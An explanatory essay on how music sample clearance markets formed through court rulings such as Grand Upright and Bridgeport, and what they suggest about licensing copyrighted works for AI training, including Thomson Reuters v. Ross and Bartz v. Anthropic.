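# How Sample Clearance Markets Formed and What They Teach About Licensing AI Training Data

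## Samples, training copies and the kinds of licence

A sample is a piece of an existing recording that a musician copies into a new one, such as a drum break, a piano line or a shouted word. In the late 1980s producers made whole records from samples, mostly without asking permission. Lawsuits and industry practice then led to a market for samples. A musician now generally needs permission from a sample's owners before releasing a record that contains it, and usually pays for that permission. The music business calls this sample clearance.

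Developers of generative AI have reached a comparable point. They train models on very large collections of text, sound and images, each known as a training corpus. They have copied much of that material without permission, and owners have sued. Some developers now buy training licences, which permit them to copy works to train a model. The question is what the older market can teach about the newer one: what made people pay, how they set prices, who could refuse, and who ended up in a stronger position.

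Musicians still clear samples one use at a time. Collective licences, under which one payment covers a whole repertoire, developed for other uses of music, such as radio play and cover versions. In *Music Licensing*, a law textbook chapter, Contreras (2022) mentions a compulsory licence for sampling only as a reform proposed by two scholars, Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola.

### One song, two copyrights

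Lil Nas X's "Old Town Road" uses samples from "34 Ghosts IV", an instrumental written by Trent Reznor and Atticus Ross and recorded by Nine Inch Nails. A producer, YoungKio, sampled the banjo and other instruments from that recording to make a beat and offered it in an online shop. Lil Nas X licensed the beat for $30 and added lyrics. This history comes from *Sampling, Interpolations, Beat Stores and More*, a U.S. Copyright Office handout for musicians.

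"34 Ghosts IV" carries two copyrights, one in the composition (the melody and any words) and one in the recording by Nine Inch Nails. YoungKio copied part of the recording, and in doing so also used Reznor and Ross's composition. The $30 paid for YoungKio's beat could not, by itself, buy permission to use what Nine Inch Nails owned. Lil Nas X renegotiated with YoungKio once the song had outgrown the original terms, and secured a separate licence for the sample.

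Different companies often hold the two rights. According to *Music Copyright 101* (Sholder and Raviv, 2023), songwriters typically own the composition right at first and often share it with a music publisher or transfer it outright, while the performer's record label typically owns the recording right. A sampler may therefore need permission from two owners who set their prices separately, and either owner can stop the release.

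The Verve found this out with "Bittersweet Symphony", a 1997 single that sampled an orchestral version of a Rolling Stones song. By Contreras's account, the band licensed a five-note segment for half of the song's royalties. The Stones' former manager Allen Klein then claimed that the band had used more than it had paid for, and The Verve lost all its songwriting royalties. Another former manager, Andrew Oldham, who owned the sampled recording, sued for a further $1.7 million. (Mick Jagger and Keith Richards handed their rights in the song back in 2019.)

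A musician can avoid needing the recording right by playing the passage again in the studio. This practice, called interpolation, requires only the composition right, because the US recording right does not cover a new recording that only imitates the old one, however closely. Taylor Swift relied on the same rule when she re-recorded her album *Fearless*, whose original recordings she did not own. The two rights are separate partly because Congress expressly protected compositions in 1831 but gave recordings federal protection only from 1972.

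### Where copying happens when a developer builds a model

The copy that matters in sampling is on the finished record, where anyone can hear it. Building a model involves copying at several points, most of which the public can't see. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) goes through them in order.

Developers first collect works. Many download text from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Scraped web text, including Common Crawl, made up 82 percent by weight of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Some developers have also used pirated material. The Pile, a public dataset used to train a number of language models, included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers then make more copies as they prepare the corpus. They filter out poor material, strip web pages of menus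 and buttons, merge datasets, and sometimes repeat favoured sources so that the model trains on them more often. Hardly anyone who wrote to the Office disputed that this stage involves copying that copyright law reserves to owners. The copying still falls within owners' rights if the developer later deletes the files.

The developer then moves the corpus to fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. A new model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Software repeatedly compares the model's output with the training examples and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. The batches are also brief copies. Whether they last long enough to count as copies in law depends on the hardware and software (one court found 1.2 seconds in a buffer too short), but this may matter little because the developer has already made so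 many other copies.

The dispute is over whether the finished weights contain copies. Google told the Office that no copy of the training data is present in a model. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the weights of the image model Stable Diffusion take up about 4 gigabytes, while the images behind it take up about 80,000, so the model cannot hold them all, though it can still hold some. Researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 the first word of Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model assigned a 20 percent chance to "green" coming next, and more than 90 percent to each later word.

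The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that if a model can reproduce a work that the user has not supplied, the work must exist in some form in the model's weights. On that view, even downloading such a model may be copying the work. How much models memorise is also disputed. Meta cited a study that put memorisation at around one percent for one language model. The Office replied that the training corpus held over 200 million documents, so one percent may not be trivial.

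Finally, the model may produce output close to a protected work. Users have obtained near-exact film stills, recognisable characters and passages of news stories. The Office thinks such outputs likely infringe, but they are a separate matter from the copying done for training. Suno, an AI music company sued by the record industry, based its defence on that distinction. In a filing quoted in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Dornis and Stober, 2025), it told a US court that its training data include "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, except those behind paywalls or passwords. It argued that fair use covers copying in a back-end process hidden from the public to make a new product that does not infringe.

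Training also differs from retrieval, in which a system looks something up to answer a question. If a user asks Anthropic's assistant Claude which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys, the system can search the web, fetch the full text of articles from CBS or Billboard, and give them to the model along with the question. Retrieval copies particular articles when they are needed and does not change the model's weights. A system could record each article it fetched, and its operator could pay for each use. Uses are harder to count in training, because an article's effect is spread across weights that millions of other documents also shaped. News publishers worry especially about retrieval, since a good summary can replace a visit to their site.

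### Fair use and copying too slight to count

Some unlicensed copying is legal. The main US defence for AI developers is fair use, which a judge assesses by weighing at least four factors. The defendant has to prove that the copying was fair use.

1. *The purpose and character of the use.* Did the copier do something new with the work, or use it for much the same purpose as the original? Was the use commercial?
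2. *The nature of the work.* Copying facts is easier to excuse than copying fiction or music, and it also matters whether the owner had published the work.
3. *The amount taken*, measured against the whole work. A sample may be two seconds of a song. Training usually takes in entire works.
4. *The effect on the market for the work.* This covers lost sales, and the U.S. Copyright Office also considers lost licence fees and the dilution of a market by competing output.

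No formula determines whether copying is fair use. The U.S. Copyright Office says it is fiction that using seven seconds or less of a song is always fair use. The same act of copying can also be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a court might accept a developer's first, broad round of training on a set of articles but reject its use of those articles for retrieval.

If owners have a working market in training licences, a developer who copies without paying deprives them of a fee they could have earned. Under the fourth factor, each deal that one developer signs may therefore weaken another's defence. The factors also leave room for disagreement over training in general. Meta told the Office that training identifies language patterns and does not set out to extract anyone's protected expression. Dornis and Stober argue that generative models imitate the style and structure of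 their training data, take in whole works, and can reduce demand for the originals. Their case is strongest where a model's output competes directly with its training data, as machine-made songs may, and weaker for a model that sorts customer emails.

In the EU, by contrast, an exception permits commercial text and data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections, unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. Dornis and Stober argue that this exception does not cover training generative models.

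De minimis copying is so slight that the law does not treat it as infringement, so the defendant does not need a defence such as fair use. Here too, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright*, there is no fixed amount of music that a musician may always use freely. The doctrine matters a good deal for a one-second sample, although courts have split over whether it applies to recordings at all. It matters very little for a training corpus, because developers typically copy whole works, but it might help a developer defend a model's output if only a few ordinary words match.

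### Damages and injunctions

An owner who wins in a US court can claim actual losses plus the infringer's profits. Losses are often hard to prove, particularly when a sample is short or when one book sits among millions, so Congress gave owners the alternative of statutory damages. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, a chapter of the federal copyright law, sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work. A court may award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. To qualify for statutory damages, the owner must have registered the work in time.

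Courts award statutory damages per work infringed, not per copy sold, so the same range produces very different totals in the two markets. For a record with ten unlicensed recordings on it, the ordinary minimum is $7,500. If a court found infringement of all 196,640 books in the Pile, and each was a separate, properly registered work, the ordinary minimum would be about $147 million and the wilful maximum about $29.5 billion. Even an award far below that maximum would be large enough for a developer's lawyers to take the risk seriously.

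Besides awarding money, a court may issue an injunction (an order to stop infringing), which applies throughout the United States, and may order the destruction of infringing copies and the masters used to make them. Neither order is automatic, but the possibility lets an owner ask for more once a record is out. Suppose a record will earn $100,000 and the producer could replace a sample in it for $2,000 before release. An owner who demands $10,000 at that point will probably lose the sale. After release, the producer risks losing the rest of the record's income, so $10,000 looks cheap by comparison.

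Owners in this position are holdouts. They can refuse or wait for a higher price because the project cannot go ahead without them. Contreras gives the example of Allen Klein, who controlled Sam Cooke's song "Wonderful World". Klein saw a rough cut of the 1985 film *Witness* and realised that the producers would have to reshoot a barn dance if they could not use the song, so he asked for $200,000 and received it.

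A trained model may be harder to fix than a record with an uncleared sample. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, told the U.S. Copyright Office that no technology could yet effectively remove entire works at scale from a model after training. If a court ordered a developer to stop using a model, the developer might have to train a new one. Owners whose works have already been used in training therefore have most of the leverage. A developer who asks beforehand can leave out a single author's book, because one book contributes so little to a model.

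### Four kinds of licence

Two questions separate the licences that matter here. Can the owner refuse? And who sets the price?

| Licence | Can the owner refuse? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Individually negotiated | Yes | The owner and the user |
| Blanket | Yes, by staying out of the collecting society, but a member generally cannot turn away one user | The society and the user; in the US, a court may decide if they cannot agree |
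| Compulsory | No | Public officials, unless the two sides agree on a rate |
| Extended collective | Yes, but only by opting out | The society and the user, under government oversight |

Sample clearance belongs in the first row, as does the deal for "34 Ghosts IV", because Nine Inch Nails could have refused or named any price. A blanket licence covers a whole repertoire for one fee or rate, and a collecting society grants it on behalf of many owners. A bar that plays music buys one from a society such as ASCAP instead of contacting each songwriter.

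Under a compulsory licence, the law itself gives permission. Anyone may record a cover of a song that its owner has already released, provided they pay the set royalty and follow the rules. This licence covers only the composition, so it does not permit sampling the recording. The categories can overlap, as when US streaming services obtain composition rights through a compulsory licence that is also a blanket licence covering the repertoire.

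An extended collective licence is issued by a society that already represents a substantial number of owners in a field. The government authorises the society to license everyone else's works of the same kind as well, including works by people who have never heard of it. Some European countries have used these licences for other purposes. According to Justia's *Sample Clearance for Copyrighted Music to Avoid Legal Liability*, a legal guide for musicians, many owners refuse to clear samples and others are impossible to find, and a musician who has tried and failed to reach an owner still has no permission. Under an extended collective licence, the user could go ahead, and the society would hold the missing owner's share of the money.

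## How court rulings made unlicensed sampling costly

### Release first, pay later

In 1987 the rap group Boogie Down Productions released *Criminal Minded* without clearing any of its samples, including one from AC/DC's "Back in Black". AC/DC never sued, and the group's frontman, KRS-One, later said he still didn't know why. Public Enemy layered dozens of fragments into one song, and didn't clear samples for *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990) or for the group's previous album, *It Takes a Nation of Millions to Hold Us Back* (1988). For *Creative License*, McLeod, DiCola and colleagues (2011) interviewed many of the musicians involved, including Public Enemy's lyricist, Chuck D, who said the group hadn't needed to clear those albums because "copyright law didn't affect us yet". The law already protected both compositions and new recordings, so he was describing a lack of enforcement.

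Owners who noticed a sample often just asked for money. The duo EPMD cleared none of the samples on their first album. Eric Clapton wanted $10,000 for their loop of his recording of "I Shot the Sheriff", and the funk musician Roger Troutman wanted $5,000. Neither man sued. "We just paid them and that was that," EPMD's Erick Sermon recalled. A hit could cost much more. MC Hammer reportedly gave Rick James half of the composition royalties from sales of "U Can't Touch This", which relies heavily on James's "Super Freak", and a share of the songwriting credit (Bagdade, *Digital Sound Sampling*, 1992).

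In 1987 the musician Jimmy Castor sued the Beastie Boys and their label, Def Jam, over less than two seconds of sound on their first album. The Turtles, a 1960s pop group, sued De La Soul for sampling "You Showed Me". The law professor Peter Menell, in *Adapting Copyright for the Mashup Generation*, repeats the reported settlement figure of $1.7 million but notes that McLeod and DiCola doubt it. Both suits settled, as did the other well-known sampling suits of the time, so by late 1991 no judge had ruled on whether sampling infringed copyright.

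Record companies had a reason to avoid a court ruling on sampling. They owned old recordings that rappers were sampling, but they also sold new records full of samples, so a label that won a lawsuit over its back catalogue might have made its own artists' albums illegal. By Bagdade's account, no record company sued over samples from its catalogue until December 1991, and the one that did was a small independent. Some lawyers told musicians not to ask for permission, because if an owner refused and the musician used the sample anyway, the refusal would help the owner prove wilful infringement and claim higher damages.

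### *Grand Upright v. Warner*

In March 1991 the rapper Biz Markie recorded "Alone Again" for his album *I Need a Haircut*. He and his producers looped the first eight bars of Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 hit "Alone Again (Naturally)" and also took the three words of its title. Markie's lawyer sent a tape to O'Sullivan's brother and agent and asked for consent. Markie's label, the Warner subsidiary Cold Chillin' Records, released the album before the two sides reached an agreement. O'Sullivan then refused permission and demanded that the album come off the market. Grand Upright Music, which held his copyrights, sued.

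On 17 December 1991, a federal trial court in New York decided *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc.* Judge Kevin Duffy began his opinion with "Thou shalt not steal." The defendants admitted using the song, so Duffy thought the only issue was who owned it, and he spent most of his short opinion on that. He found the lawyer's letter especially persuasive, reasoning that nobody would offer to pay for material that no one owned. He concluded that the defendants knew they were violating O'Sullivan's rights and did so to sell "thousands upon thousands of records". He granted a preliminary injunction and referred the defendants to federal prosecutors, who never brought charges. Warner had to recall thousands of albums, and the parties soon settled.

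Duffy did not consider whether Markie had taken a substantial part of the song or whether fair use excused the copying, and he did not distinguish the composition right from the recording right. When the defendants argued that other rap musicians did the same thing, he called the argument self-refuting. Falstrom (1994), in *Thou Shalt Not Steal*, criticised Duffy for creating a harsh rule in an opinion "devoid of reasoning or precedent".

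Markie might well have lost anyway. He had looped a recognisable opening and taken the song's best-known words, so it would have been hard to call the copying trivial. The missing analysis mattered more to musicians who used shorter or heavily altered samples, because they could not tell from the opinion whether they were infringing too. The decision also came from a trial court, so it didn't bind other courts.

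### Clearance before 1991

In the usual history, this one case created sample clearance. *No Infringement Intended*, an article on the intellectual property news site IPWatchdog, calls it the "single, definitive legal ruling" that changed everything.

The evidence in the case suggests that clearing samples was already an established practice. Warner had a department for clearing samples, and every defendant who testified knew that a musician needed a licence. Markie's lawyers complained in a letter that Cold Chillin' had waited for permission to use some Eagles samples but had not done so this time. Other sources suggest that clearance was fairly common by then. Mario Caldato Jr., who engineered the Beastie Boys' 1989 album *Paul's Boutique*, told McLeod and colleagues that the group spent over $250,000 on sample clearances. That figure is one engineer's estimate, given long afterwards, but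 it is still evidence that some artists paid for samples before 1991.

Bagdade describes several kinds of deals that musicians and owners were already making. Owners occasionally allowed a trivial use for free. More often the musician paid a flat fee, and sometimes a royalty on each copy sold. Much of his account comes from Broussard's *Current and Suggested Business Practices for the Licensing of Digital Samples* (1991). At least one publisher and one label were buying every new rap record that reached the charts to check it for samples of their music.

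Still, the ruling changed how labels behaved. Some added contract clauses that made the artist responsible for unlicensed samples. Others asked artists to list every sample and clear each one before release. Copyright owners also began to make claims over sounds that musicians had rarely cleared. Within a week of the decision, Tuff 'n' Rumble Management sued Def Jam over the drum break that opens "Impeach the President". Until then, Bagdade says, musicians had generally sought permission for melodies and harmonies but not for drums. That case settled as well.

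The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later wrote that *Grand Upright* had led to "a significant increase in licensing requests". It gave no count and acknowledged that precise licensing figures were impossible to find, because samples that owners miss or ignore leave no record. Menell points to other causes in the same years. The press had covered the early lawsuits and the large reported settlements, major labels were signing more rap acts, and those labels had discovered that they could earn money from old recordings by licensing samples.

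Labels had begun to clear samples before Duffy ruled. His decision made it much riskier to release a record and negotiate over its samples afterwards, and it probably encouraged owners to make claims over smaller samples. By 1996, before De La Soul started recording, their label was going through a list of people not to sample, which included George Harrison because he didn't like rap.

### Fair use and samples too small to notice

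In 1993 a federal judge in New Jersey did some of the analysis that Duffy had skipped. The defendants in *Jarvis v. A&M Records* had sampled a keyboard riff and a sung passage containing the words "free your body". They argued that they had infringed only if listeners would confuse the two songs as wholes. The judge rejected that test, asked whether the samples were a substantial portion of the older song, and refused to rule for the defendants without a trial.

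A year later the Supreme Court gave musicians a possible defence in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew had made a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and offered the original song's publisher, Acuff-Rose, payment and credit. Acuff-Rose refused, and the group released the parody anyway. A trial court found fair use, reasoning that the parody mocked the blandness of the original, took only enough to make the target clear, and was unlikely to reduce demand for Orbison's version. The Sixth Circuit reversed, stressing that the group was out to make money and had taken the heart of the original.

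The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision. Justice David Souter wrote that courts should give weight to how transformative a new work is, meaning how much it adds a new purpose or meaning to what it borrows. They should not presume that a commercial use harms the original's market. The Court also said that asking for permission and failing to get it does not weaken a musician's fair use defence, which gave musicians one less reason not to ask. The justices sent the dispute back for more evidence on market harm, and the parties settled before any court finally decided whether the parody was fair use.

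The decision helps musicians most when they are commenting on the song they borrow from. A producer who loops a drum break because it sounds good has a weaker argument. According to Menell, few labels or artists were willing to test the defence.

Samplers could also argue that they had copied too little to infringe. In *Newton v. Diamond*, the Beastie Boys had repeated six seconds of a James Newton piece for flute and voice more than forty times. They had licensed the recording but not the composition, so the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disregarded Newton's playing and considered only what he had written. The sample contained three sung notes, C, D flat and C, over a C on the flute. In its final opinion, in 2004, the court ruled for the Beastie Boys because an average audience would not recognise Newton's work as a composer in those notes.

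*Newton* left open what would happen if a musician took something equally slight from a recording without a licence. The Sixth Circuit's *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005) gave one answer. The dispute concerned N.W.A.'s "100 Miles and Runnin'", which appeared in the 1998 film *I Got the Hook Up* and sampled two seconds of guitar from Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam". N.W.A. had lowered the sample's pitch and looped it to run for about seven seconds in each of five places. The music publisher Bridgeport had already licensed the composition, in an agreement that also covered the film company, but Westbound Records, which claimed the recording right, had not licensed the recording.

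The trial judge listened to both songs and ruled for the film company because he decided that no reasonable juror would recognise the source without being told, even one who knew the music of Funkadelic's leader, George Clinton. The appeals judges said they would have agreed under the usual test, but they held that it didn't apply to recordings.

The copyright statute permits a recording that imitates another only if it consists "entirely" of independently made sounds. The judges inferred from the word "entirely" that this permission does not cover a recording containing any copied sound, however short. "Get a license or do not sample," they wrote. They added that nobody samples by accident, and that a simple rule would spare courts from comparing hundreds of pairs of songs.

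The judges didn't think this would do much harm to creativity, because a musician could always play the passage again in the studio. For the same reason, they expected that an owner could not charge more for a sample than it would cost to re-create it. That may hold for three notes on a guitar, but it is less convincing for a singer's voice or an unusual drum sound. Bagdade noted that producers sometimes sample a sound because they cannot practically imitate it. Re-recording a passage, known as interpolation, also costs more than the studio time because it still requires the rights to the composition.

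Bridgeport and Westbound later sued over an uncleared sample of an Ohio Players song in the title track of The Notorious B.I.G.'s *Ready to Die*. A trial court awarded them more than $4 million, though an appeals court found the punitive part of the award excessive. The trial court also barred sales of the album, which could return to shops only after its producers had removed the sample and remastered it. In 2006 the Knack sued Run-DMC over a guitar riff in "It's Tricky", which had been out for twenty years, and also sued Apple's iTunes store and Amazon for selling the song.

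The Ninth Circuit rejected the *Bridgeport* rule in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016). The owner of the disco track "Love Break" claimed that Madonna's producer, Shep Pettibone, had sampled a single 0.23-second burst of horns from it for her 1990 hit "Vogue". The owner said Pettibone had filtered out the other instruments, moved the chord up half a step, shortened it and added effects. The horns occur only five or six times in "Vogue", always with other instruments.

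The defendants denied sampling anything, but the judges assumed for the sake of argument that they had. They held that an average audience would not recognise the source, so neither copyright was infringed. They also held that Congress had never removed the exception for trivial copying of recordings, because permission to imitate recordings does not imply that every tiny copy is illegal. One judge dissented and would have followed the Sixth Circuit.

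That left two appeals courts in disagreement. The Sixth Circuit's rule binds federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, including Nashville, while the Ninth Circuit's binds those in Los Angeles. As of 2026 the Supreme Court had not settled the question, according to Musicologize's guide to the case, *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*. A label that sells a record nationwide can't count on being sued in California, so it has good reason to follow the stricter rule.

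### Kraftwerk and the European rule

European courts have spent more than twenty years on a dispute over a two-second sample. In 1997 the German producer Moses Pelham looped a piece of rhythm from Kraftwerk's "Metall auf Metall" (1977) under the rap song "Nur mir". Kraftwerk's founders sued in Germany, where the courts have twice asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret European law.

In *Pelham v. Hütter* (2019), the EU court held that sampling a recording without permission can infringe its producer's rights, even when the sample is very short, unless the sample is so altered that listeners cannot recognise it. In practice this is closer to the Ninth Circuit's approach than to the Sixth's, since the EU and Ninth Circuit tests both depend on what people can hear.

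On 14 April 2026 the court ruled on what counts as pastiche. EU law lets member states permit copying for caricature, parody or pastiche, and Germany adopted that exception in June 2021. In a press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), the court explained that a pastiche evokes an existing work but differs noticeably from it. It must also use elements of that work in a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue", such as a tribute, an open imitation of style, or a joke or criticism at the original's expense. Musicians do not have to prove that they intended a pastiche, as long as someone who knows the original could recognise the dialogue. Plagiarism and hidden imitation do not qualify, and the exception does not cover every other creative use.

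Under the two rulings, a musician may use a sample without a licence if nobody can recognise it, or if a knowledgeable listener can recognise it and hears a response to the original. A recognisable loop that has nothing to do with its source probably still needs a licence. The German Federal Court of Justice must now apply the test to "Nur mir". It has already noted a lower court's findings that the song engages artistically with Kraftwerk's rhythm, which should help Pelham. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* (2026) cites commentators who called the ruling a victory for artistic reuse, but musicians still can't be sure before releasing a record which loops a court will treat as dialogue.

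### Why pay when the law is unclear?

A producer who would probably win in court may still do better to buy a licence, but not when the owner is unlikely to notice the sample and would demand only a modest payment. Suppose, using invented figures, that clearing a short sample costs $5,000 and that the owner has a one in five chance of noticing an uncleared one. If the owner would then demand $10,000, as Clapton did from EPMD, the expected cost of not asking is a fifth of that, or $2,000. This is less than the licence fee, so it makes sense to release the record and wait.

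Now suppose the owner would sue instead. Say that a defence costs $40,000. In the *Bridgeport* litigation, the trial court awarded the film company $41,813.30 in fees and costs, and that was for a case it had won without a trial. Say too that the producer has a 70 percent chance of winning, and that losing would cost another $80,000, made up of $30,000 in statutory damages and $50,000 in lost sales. The expected cost of not asking is then:

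0.2 × ($40,000 + 0.3 × $80,000) = $12,800

The $5,000 licence is now much cheaper, even though the producer would probably win. The licence would be cheaper even if the producer were certain to win, because a one in five chance of a $40,000 legal bill has an expected cost of $8,000. A court may order the loser to pay the winner's fees, but musicians can't rely on that. In the "Vogue" case, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the defendants' award of fees and told the trial court to reconsider it, because the owner had reasonably relied on *Bridgeport*.

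Most disputes would settle before they cost this much, but the threat of a lawsuit raises the price of a settlement. Once the owner has sued, the producer in this example expects to lose $64,000 by fighting, so settling for $30,000 would be cheaper. The owner doesn't need a strong case to demand that amount. The Sixth Circuit observed that licensing appeared to be cheaper than litigating.

The calculation depends on the price of the licence, though. If the owner wanted $15,000 in advance, the producer would do better to leave the sample out or use it without a licence and risk being sued. An AI developer would also have to pay to find and bargain with the owners of millions of works. A developer could therefore face a much larger legal threat than any rapper did and still license only part of its training corpus, starting with works whose owners are most likely to sue.

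## What courts have decided about unlicensed AI training

Copyright owners had filed more than 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, according to Kupferschmid's (2026) article *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for owners. Fair use is the central issue in most of the suits. Three American trial judges ruled on that defence in 2025 and disagreed about what kind of harm an owner can claim. An appeals court has since reviewed one of those rulings, in a case about a legal search engine.

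### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an online service that lawyers use to find court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions themselves. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, each of which briefly summarizes one legal point and links to the passage where the judge made it. The editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language.

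Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a rival to Thomson Reuters's Westlaw that would take questions in plain language. Their program searched about ten million court opinions and returned the passages that best answered the question, but it could not write text of its own. It had to learn from examples what a good answer looked like. Ross sought a licence from Thomson Reuters but did not get one, according to *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a report on the appeal hearing by the law firm Sterne Kessler. Ross then paid LegalEase Solutions for about 25,000 training memos.

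Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained in the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, that the memo writers based their questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes. The passage graded "great" was usually the one Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote, so Ross's program was learning partly from their matching.

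Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed the following year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, decided in 2023 that a jury should settle the fair use question. He later changed his mind, saying his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough", according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright 'Fair Use' Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025). On 11 February 2025 he held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that fair use did not excuse the infringement.

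Bibas looked for memo questions that Ross could not have taken from the opinions. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely matched the memo questions but differed from the opinions. Bibas compared the texts and decided that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of those headnotes.

On fair use, Bibas found that Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing research tool, harming both the market for legal research and a potential market for AI training data. He wrote that an effect on the potential market "is enough". Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) points out that Ross lost on market harm because it hadn't produced enough evidence that no market for training data could exist. Any developer would find that hard to prove. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected that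 Bibas barely explained why Ross's copying differed from the copying behind Google Books, which other judges had allowed.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She found the headnotes original because the editors had to choose which points to summarise and how to word them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force, because an editor has only so many ways to state a legal rule accurately in 800 characters.

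Ross's main fair use argument was that it never showed a headnote to anyone, and that its customers saw only passages from public court opinions. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa (2026) explains that the judges accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use, but focused on its purpose. Ross and Westlaw both used headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Google Books, by contrast, had scanned books to build a search tool that served a different purpose from the books and might lead readers to buy them.

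Ross also relied on older cases in which programmers had copied software because they needed to make other programs work with it. The judges replied that Ross could have written its own questions from ten million free opinions it already had. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," they wrote. The *Bridgeport* judges had used much the same reasoning about samples, noting that a musician could replay a passage instead of copying the recording.

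Taking only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes did not help Ross either. That share is about 22,000 headnotes, roughly ten times the number covered by Bibas's ruling. The judges treated each headnote as a complete work and thought Ross had needed none of them. They found that only the second factor favored Ross, and only slightly, because the headnotes were published and mostly factual.

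### Did the appeals court count lost licence fees?

Many AI developers don't compete directly with the people whose work they copy. It matters a great deal to these developers whether Ross lost because it built a rival to Westlaw or because it avoided paying for training data.

Thomson Reuters argued both points on appeal. It cited Ross's payment to a third party, after Ross had failed to get a licence, as evidence of a market for training data. Ross answered that nobody bought individual headnotes and that no other company had used headnotes to train AI.

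Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the judges sided with Thomson Reuters on this too, and quotes their finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". According to Mills, the judges noted that Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on headnotes, and held that a market could exist even if no outsider had yet bought a licence. Brinsa instead attributes the finding of market harm to Ross building a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

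Both accounts may be right, because a court can find two kinds of harm, but direct competition is the firmer basis for the decision. Montgomery-Reeves summarised her reasons at the start of the opinion, citing Ross's "highly similar purpose" and its ambition to compete directly, and did not mention licence fees there. At the hearing in June she had said that Ross "aimed to serve as a commercial substitute for Westlaw", according to MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability, in Ross*.

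The judges never had to decide whether a lost licensing fee would be enough to defeat fair use without the competition, so Mills goes too far in concluding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Mills also says that the Third Circuit affirmed *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California case it had no power to review. Owners can still quote the sentence about a rapidly developing market in other lawsuits, and probably will.

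The judges also stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists other differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with their owner. Even so, Madigan (2026) sees a threat to generative AI companies in another Copyright Alliance article, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The threat is greatest for a company that trains on songs to sell songs, because it can't easily claim that its product has a different purpose from its training data. A company that trains a coding assistant partly on novels can make that claim more easily.

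### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over two collections of books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". He held that it was also fair for Anthropic to scan books it had bought, because it had only replaced each paper copy with a digital one. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies, even if it later trained on some of them.

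Alsup rejected both of the authors' main arguments about market harm. They said Claude would produce a flood of competing books, and he compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. They also said they had lost training fees, and he replied that copyright law did not entitle them to the market for licensing books as training data. Alsup said it would have been a different case if the authors had claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books.

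He then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone with an eligible book in two of the pirate libraries. The final list had 482,460 works. Statutory damages would have been about $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, and about $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. Although Anthropic had won on training, it still faced a trial that might have ruined it.

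Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees. The amount per work is roughly four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and 2 percent of the maximum for wilful infringement, so a one in fifty chance of the maximum award would have had about the same expected cost as settling. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to Mills, and the settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files.

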